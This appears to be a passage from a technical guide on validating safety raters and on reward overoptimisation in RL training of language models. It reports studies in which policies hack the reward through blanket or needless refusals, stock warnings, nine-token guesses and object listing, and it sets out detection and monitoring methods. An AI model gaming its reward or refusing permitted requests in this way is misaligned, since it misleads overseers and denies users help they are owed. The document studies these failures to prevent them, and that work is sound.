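These results all suggest setting the pass marks first, then labelling some responses from each new model, before relying on a rater's scores for that model.

The team first runs the new model on its usual prompts, including harmless ones, with the system prompt and settings that users will get. The labelled sample has to include responses that the rater passed as safe, which the Coin Flip audit left out. A random sample would contain few unsafe responses, so sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately is more efficient. For example, if the rater flags 2,000 of 20,000 responses, the team would draw one sample from those 2,000 and another from the remaining 18,000.

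| Group | Responses | Labelled | Unsafe in sample | Estimated unsafe in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 300 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 18,000 | 600 | 6 | 180 |

An estimated 1,180 responses, or 5.9%, are unsafe, and this estimate doesn't need the correction formula. The rater missed 180 of them, a false-safe rate of 15%, and wrongly flagged 1,000 of the 18,820 safe responses, a false-unsafe rate of 5%. The false-safe rate is very uncertain because it depends on six responses. The rater could have missed anywhere from about 70 to 390 unsafe responses, which would put the rate between 6% and 28%. The team can narrow that range by labeling more unflagged responses, ideally those that scored close to the threshold and those on topics where a miss would be most serious, as long as it weights them correctly afterwards.

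At least two people should label each response without seeing the rater's scores or the model's name. For a multi-head rater, they should label every dimension on at least part of the sample and record refusals separately. The team can then compare each head's errors on the new model with its errors on models the team has already admitted.

The right response to a bad result depends on whether the rater still ranks responses correctly. If a head's AUC is as high as before but its error rates have changed, recalibration may be enough. The team can move the threshold, or fit two numbers, $c$ and $d$, so that $\sigma(cs + d)$ matches the observed share of safe responses at each score $s$. Both methods need fresh labels, because calibration varies widely between datasets. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 0.02 on responses to XSTest prompts and 0.27 on BeaverTails.

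If the AUC has fallen, recalibration can't raise it, because recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores. The team has to add labelled responses from the new model to the training data and retrain, holding some back for testing. Those test results will show only whether the rater has learned to rate this model's responses. To find out whether it has become better with unfamiliar models, the team has to repeat the test with whole models left out of the training data.

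Until the rater passes the check, people can review the new model's responses on the most serious dimensions, and any published comparison should use the human-labelled sample instead of the rater's raw scores. The team should also repeat a smaller version of the check from time to time, because companies often update their models without notice.

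## What happens when a model is trained against the rater

Each reinforcement learning update shifts the policy towards responses that the rater scores highly, including those it overrates by mistake, which a chatbot not trained against the rater would produce only by chance. A rater that is right 95% of the time on a fixed test can therefore be wrong far more often on the trained policy's responses. If the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving, the policy has overoptimised the reward.

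### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling, in which the rater picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, shows the effect without any training. Suppose true quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. With 16 responses, the winner scores about 2.5 above average, but half of that lead is error, because a response whose error raises its score is more likely to win. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when quality and error are normally distributed, the share of the lead that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

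Errors of this kind waste effort, but a larger $n$ still gives a better response. Rare responses that the rater badly overrates do more damage. Suppose 1% of a model's responses to harmless questions are stock refusals, each with a true quality of −3 and a score of 5. The rater scores all other responses correctly, and their quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| $n$ | KL distance, at most | Chance of picking a refusal | Rater's score | True quality |
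|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 3.60 | −0.19 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 4.83 | −2.56 |

The rater's score would keep rising as $n$ increases. True quality would also rise at first, but it would peak at about $n = 10$ and then fall far below its starting point, even though this rater is right 99% of the time on randomly chosen responses.

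The KL distance measures how far selection moves the model from its usual responses. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score below the chosen one. With ordinary sampling, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With best-of-n, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$ this is 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula is exact if no two responses can tie, and otherwise gives an upper bound. A model with only two equally likely responses to a prompt can't move more than $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is.

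### Overoptimisation before safety raters

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human annotators. They used its verdicts on 100,000 pairs to train and validate much smaller raters, optimised a policy against those, and checked the results with the large model. Its score rose and then fell, both for best-of-n and for PPO. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the curves fitted

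$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 responses. Larger raters and more preference data gave better results. Raters trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

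Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias added the amount of preference data to this kind of formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the annotator and trained raters of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

An obvious defence is to use several reward models, so that one model's errors don't decide the winner. Research from 2023 found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models share systematic errors. In the example above, averaging ten raters wouldn't help if all ten overrated the stock refusal.

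### Refusals and stock warnings

Safety data can easily teach a rater to overrate refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, and all of them are labelled "unharmful".

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) show what happens when a policy exploits a learned rater in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then ran PPO on equal numbers of prompts from each. Before PPO, one Llama model answered a question about putting out food for wild deer with ordinary feeding tips. After PPO with a standard reward model and no KL penalty, it refused on ethical grounds, brought up substance use, and kept repeating a phrase about reaching out for help. Asked how to embezzle money, the same policy rightly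 refused but then twice recommended a suicide prevention line. Other hacked responses answered the question, then added several sentences of good wishes.

The team's alternative, InfoRM, forces the rater to compress what it knows about a response into a noisy vector of 128 or 256 numbers, $s$, before scoring it. The loss for a preference pair is

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \beta \sum_{x \in \{c,\,r\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

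The second term penalizes the information the vector carries, so training favours information that helps to predict preferences. Length therefore matters less, and policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers. But compression need not remove a feature that predicts the labels, as refusal wording often does. That may be why InfoRM stopped visible hacking on helpfulness prompts but left some on harmlessness prompts.

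GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained with InfoRM against those from other policies, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The table shows InfoRM's wins and losses on harmlessness prompts; the rest were ties.

| Starting model | Against a standard reward model | Against an averaged ensemble | Against a standard reward model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.6% to 7.6% | 54.3% to 11.8% | 34.9% to 28.4% |
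| Mistral 7B | 68.6% to 9.5% | 45.6% to 28.1% | 37.6% to 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7% to 5.9% | 49.6% to 19.9% | 29.7% to 37.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% to 6.5% | 52.7% to 11.7% | 25.1% to 27.3% |

InfoRM's large lead over the standard reward model nearly disappears once the standard model has a KL penalty, and on two of the four starting models InfoRM loses slightly more often than it wins. But the penalty hurts performance on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM's Llama 2 policy beat the penalised one by 64.4% to 9.9%.

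Pair accuracy did not predict any of this. On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the standard Llama 2 reward model was right 72.3% of the time and InfoRM 72.7%.

Miao and colleagues also tried a different penalty. Hacked responses tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's compressed space, so they subtracted a multiple of the distance

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

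from the reward, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. On Llama 2, the resulting policy beat plain InfoRM on harmlessness prompts by 39.2% to 16.3%.

### A reward that pays for refusing

In July 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, reported safety experiments with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked the response for refusal phrases and assigned these points:

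| Prompt | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Refusing a risky prompt instead of answering it gains 6 points, while refusing a harmless one loses 3. If the policy can't distinguish the two, refusing scores higher on average once the chance that a prompt is risky exceeds $3/(6+3)$, or one in three. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 234 of the 649 prompts (36%) were risky, so refusing everything would earn an average of 0.12 points per prompt and answering everything would lose 0.12. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, which further favoured short refusals.

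The team trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged the responses to 320 test prompts. It counted a response as hacked if the response refused needlessly, ignored the question or relied on stock text. The table shows the share of hacked responses for three rewards.

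| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also shares words with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also names things in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but increasing model size didn't eliminate the hacking. On 54.9% of prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the simplest reward gave worse responses than it had before training. When both training and testing used ambiguous prompts, the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1%.

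Hacking rose at every size when responses earned extra points for naming things in the image. The points were meant to reward looking at the image, but hacking probably rose because a policy can collect them by listing objects. Each increase is only 7 to 11 responses, so any one could be chance, but all four go the same way. When a language model checked the use of visual evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That test used questions about charts, so the change of checker may not be the only reason for the difference.

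The amount of reward hacking also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, one exact refusal sentence scored 5 points and anything else scored at most 1. Training with GRPO led to hacked responses 48–53% of the time, depending on model size, compared with 67–68% for RLOO, a related algorithm.

These rewards are much cruder than a learned safety model, and the hacking rates depend on one judge from the same family as the policies. But the arithmetic applies more widely. If a combined reward penalizes an unsafe answer ten times as heavily as a needless refusal, refusing gives a higher expected reward whenever the answer has more than a 9% chance of being unsafe.

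### Training preference and attribute heads together

Several accurate scores should be harder to fool at once than a single score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested this idea with SMORM, which puts two kinds of linear head on one language model. One head learns from preference pairs, and the others learn ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity:

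$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S \cdot (h_c - h_r)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert W_M h - y\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $y$ is the list of attribute ratings. The two terms can use different responses. After training, an operator can use the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or a mix.

The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma rater on 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and on ratings from HelpSteer2. They then optimised a Gemma policy against it, using prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on that collection. They ran best-of-n on 1,000 test prompts with $n$ up to 405, a KL divergence of 5 nats, and PPO on 20,000 prompts. The table shows how true quality changed.

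| Rater | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, which also learns to write text | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN, with separate heads for quality and length | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Separate preference and attribute models, combined | Rose | Worse than a standard reward model |
| SMORM | Rose furthest | Rose furthest |

SMORM's preference head did about as well alone as when its score was combined with the attribute scores. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning the attributes during training, which changes the hidden state that the preference head uses. A team could get this benefit without combining the scores. But the evidence that SMORM protects against hacking on unfamiliar prompts comes mainly from the small rater. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral rater, the standard reward model and GRM also showed no clear hacking on those prompts, although SMORM still gave better results.

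Zhang and colleagues explain why one head may be enough with a theorem. If $r_S$ is the preference score and $r_M$ the average attribute score, then under their assumptions

$$r_M \ge c\, r_S - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ that are not negative. The main assumptions are that hidden states are bounded and that responses people prefer tend to have higher total attribute ratings. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum average attribute score.

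The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the stronger this guarantee. Suppose attribute scores run from 0 to 1, $c$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A preference score of 3 then guarantees an average of at least −0.2, which every response already meets. Any two bounded scores satisfy an inequality of this form if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a response can also meet it while scoring very low on one attribute, for example by leaking a home address.

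Joint training improved accuracy on safety pairs. A Mistral model's attribute heads scored 83.6% on RewardBench safety when trained jointly on 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, compared with 54.3% when trained alone, although none of the attributes concerned safety. But the policy experiments measured general preference, so it is still unknown whether SMORM reduces blanket refusals.

### When adding rewards causes the damage

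Li, Woo and colleagues showed in October 2026 that combining rewards can ruin a policy even when each reward measures what it should. They studied a main reward that is hard to earn, such as one for correct answers, combined with an easy one, such as one for short answers.

Suppose a policy earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and it can either guess briefly or work through the problem. A guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, so it averages 1.1 points. Careful work is right 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time, so it averages 1.01. Adding the two rewards therefore favours guessing, although careful work is about nine times as likely to be right.

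Li and colleagues proved this for a simplified, averaged version of GRPO with one prompt and three possible actions. In this setting, the policy converges on the easy behaviour from any starting point, for any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them. They then trained real models on mathematics problems, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

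| Reward | Problems solved within four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Smaller of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Lagrangian limit | 22.2% | 9 |
| TAG, the proposed defence | 58.1% | 175 |

A bare guess fits in nine tokens. The proof doesn't cover taking the smaller reward, but under that rule a long, correct solution receives no reward here, so the policy is rewarded only for short answers that happen to be right. The Lagrangian method, which belongs to the same family as Safe RLHF's constraint, also failed.

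Giving brevity a small weight didn't help because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and four are short, the short ones get 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so these rewards become +1 and −1. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result. The effect also varied with model size. When a negative final answer was rewarded instead of brevity, the 0.1 weight did no harm to the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time.

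The proposed defence, trust-anchored gating (TAG), first trains a copy of the model briefly on each reward alone. It then chooses as its anchor the reward that moved the model least, measured by KL distance per token. The reasoning is that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the model a long way from its usual responses. The other rewards count only when the response earns the anchor:

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

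When correctness is the anchor and $\lambda$ for brevity is set to 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. TAG selected correctness as the anchor in every setting tested, and it kept most of the accuracy while shortening the answers by 44%.

The experiments covered mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Choosing an anchor is harder with a safety rater. If helpfulness were the anchor, a proper refusal could receive no reward. If safety were the anchor, any safe refusal would receive 0.5, while a helpful answer would receive 1 if the rater judged it safe and 0 if not. The policy would then refuse whenever an answer was more likely than not to fail the safety check. That rule is sensible only if the check is accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward, and that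 TAG doesn't handle multiple main objectives.

SMORM and TAG are compatible because SMORM uses extra dimensions to train a better rater, while TAG limits how much extra rewards can influence the policy. A team with ten safety heads can keep all ten for training the rater and for diagnosis without rewarding the policy for each one.

### What to monitor during training

The reward is a poor indicator of whether a model is exploiting the rater. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that optimising the observed reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve hidden safety performance, and sometimes worsened it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting hacked responses, in tests that included over-cautious refusals. Thresholds on the reward had an AUC of 0.58–0.79. A detector based on features of a reconstructed reward model reached 0.86–0.91,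 but it needs examples of known hacks, so it may miss new ones.

A multi-head rater lets researchers plot each dimension separately. Ideally, the plots separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones and show the lowest-scoring 5% of responses alongside the average for all responses. A single score averaged across heads can hide a decline in one dimension. With ten heads, privacy could fall from 0.90 to 0.50 without lowering that score if each of the other nine gained 0.05. Separate plots can't reveal a head that the policy has learned to exploit, because that head's scores will look excellent.

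A second rater that plays no part in the reward can reveal when the policy is exploiting the training rater. If the training rater's score rises while the second rater's falls, the policy is probably doing so. The two raters should have different base models and training data, because if both learned to overrate refusals, both will give high scores to a policy that refuses everything. The second rater becomes less independent each time the team uses it to choose a checkpoint.

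Fresh human labels on the current policy's responses are the best check on both raters, but they are expensive and imprecise for rare harms. With 300 labelled responses per checkpoint, a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 4% would be hard to distinguish from chance. It helps to label a random sample to estimate the overall rate, and an extra sample of the responses whose reward has risen most since the start of training.

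Yao and colleagues propose a measure for that extra sample, the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacked responses among those that score higher than the starting model's response to the same prompt. If it exceeds the overall hacking rate, the reward gains are concentrated on hacked responses. Despite its name, the measure doesn't depend on whether the starting model's response was also a failure, so people should label both responses.

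The refusal rate on harmless prompts, including ones that only sound alarming, is easy to track and catches the most common form of safety hacking. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" misses evasive answers, irrelevant warnings and advice too vague to use, so the team should also score helpfulness. The team also needs the rate of harmful answers to dangerous prompts, because a policy that answers everything has a refusal rate of zero.

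KL distance measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the change is good. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one is a poor guide to the other. A serious change on a few prompts can also have little effect on the average. If the starting model refused a certain kind of question once in 1,000 tries and the policy now always refuses it, the distance on those prompts is about 6.9 nats. If those prompts make up 1% of the total, the change raises the average by only 0.07 nats.

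InfoRM offers a more specific distance check. It flags a response that is further from the starting model's responses, taken as a group, than about 99% of those responses are. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking began. The check works only in InfoRM's compressed space, and it could also flag useful new behaviour. If a policy was trained with the distance penalty, a low share is weak evidence that it isn't hacking the reward, because training reduced that distance directly.

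The team should write its stopping rules before the run. It could reasonably save checkpoints at fixed intervals, pause if the refusal rate on harmless requests or the score on any serious safety dimension crosses its limit, and stop if the second rater's score falls at two checkpoints in a row. Requiring two falls reduces false alarms from noise but lets a real decline continue longer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

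Stopping early helps only if the policy improves before it gets worse. In Yao and colleagues' smallest model with the simplest reward, quality fell steadily while the reward rose, so the team would have had to return to the starting model and fix the reward.
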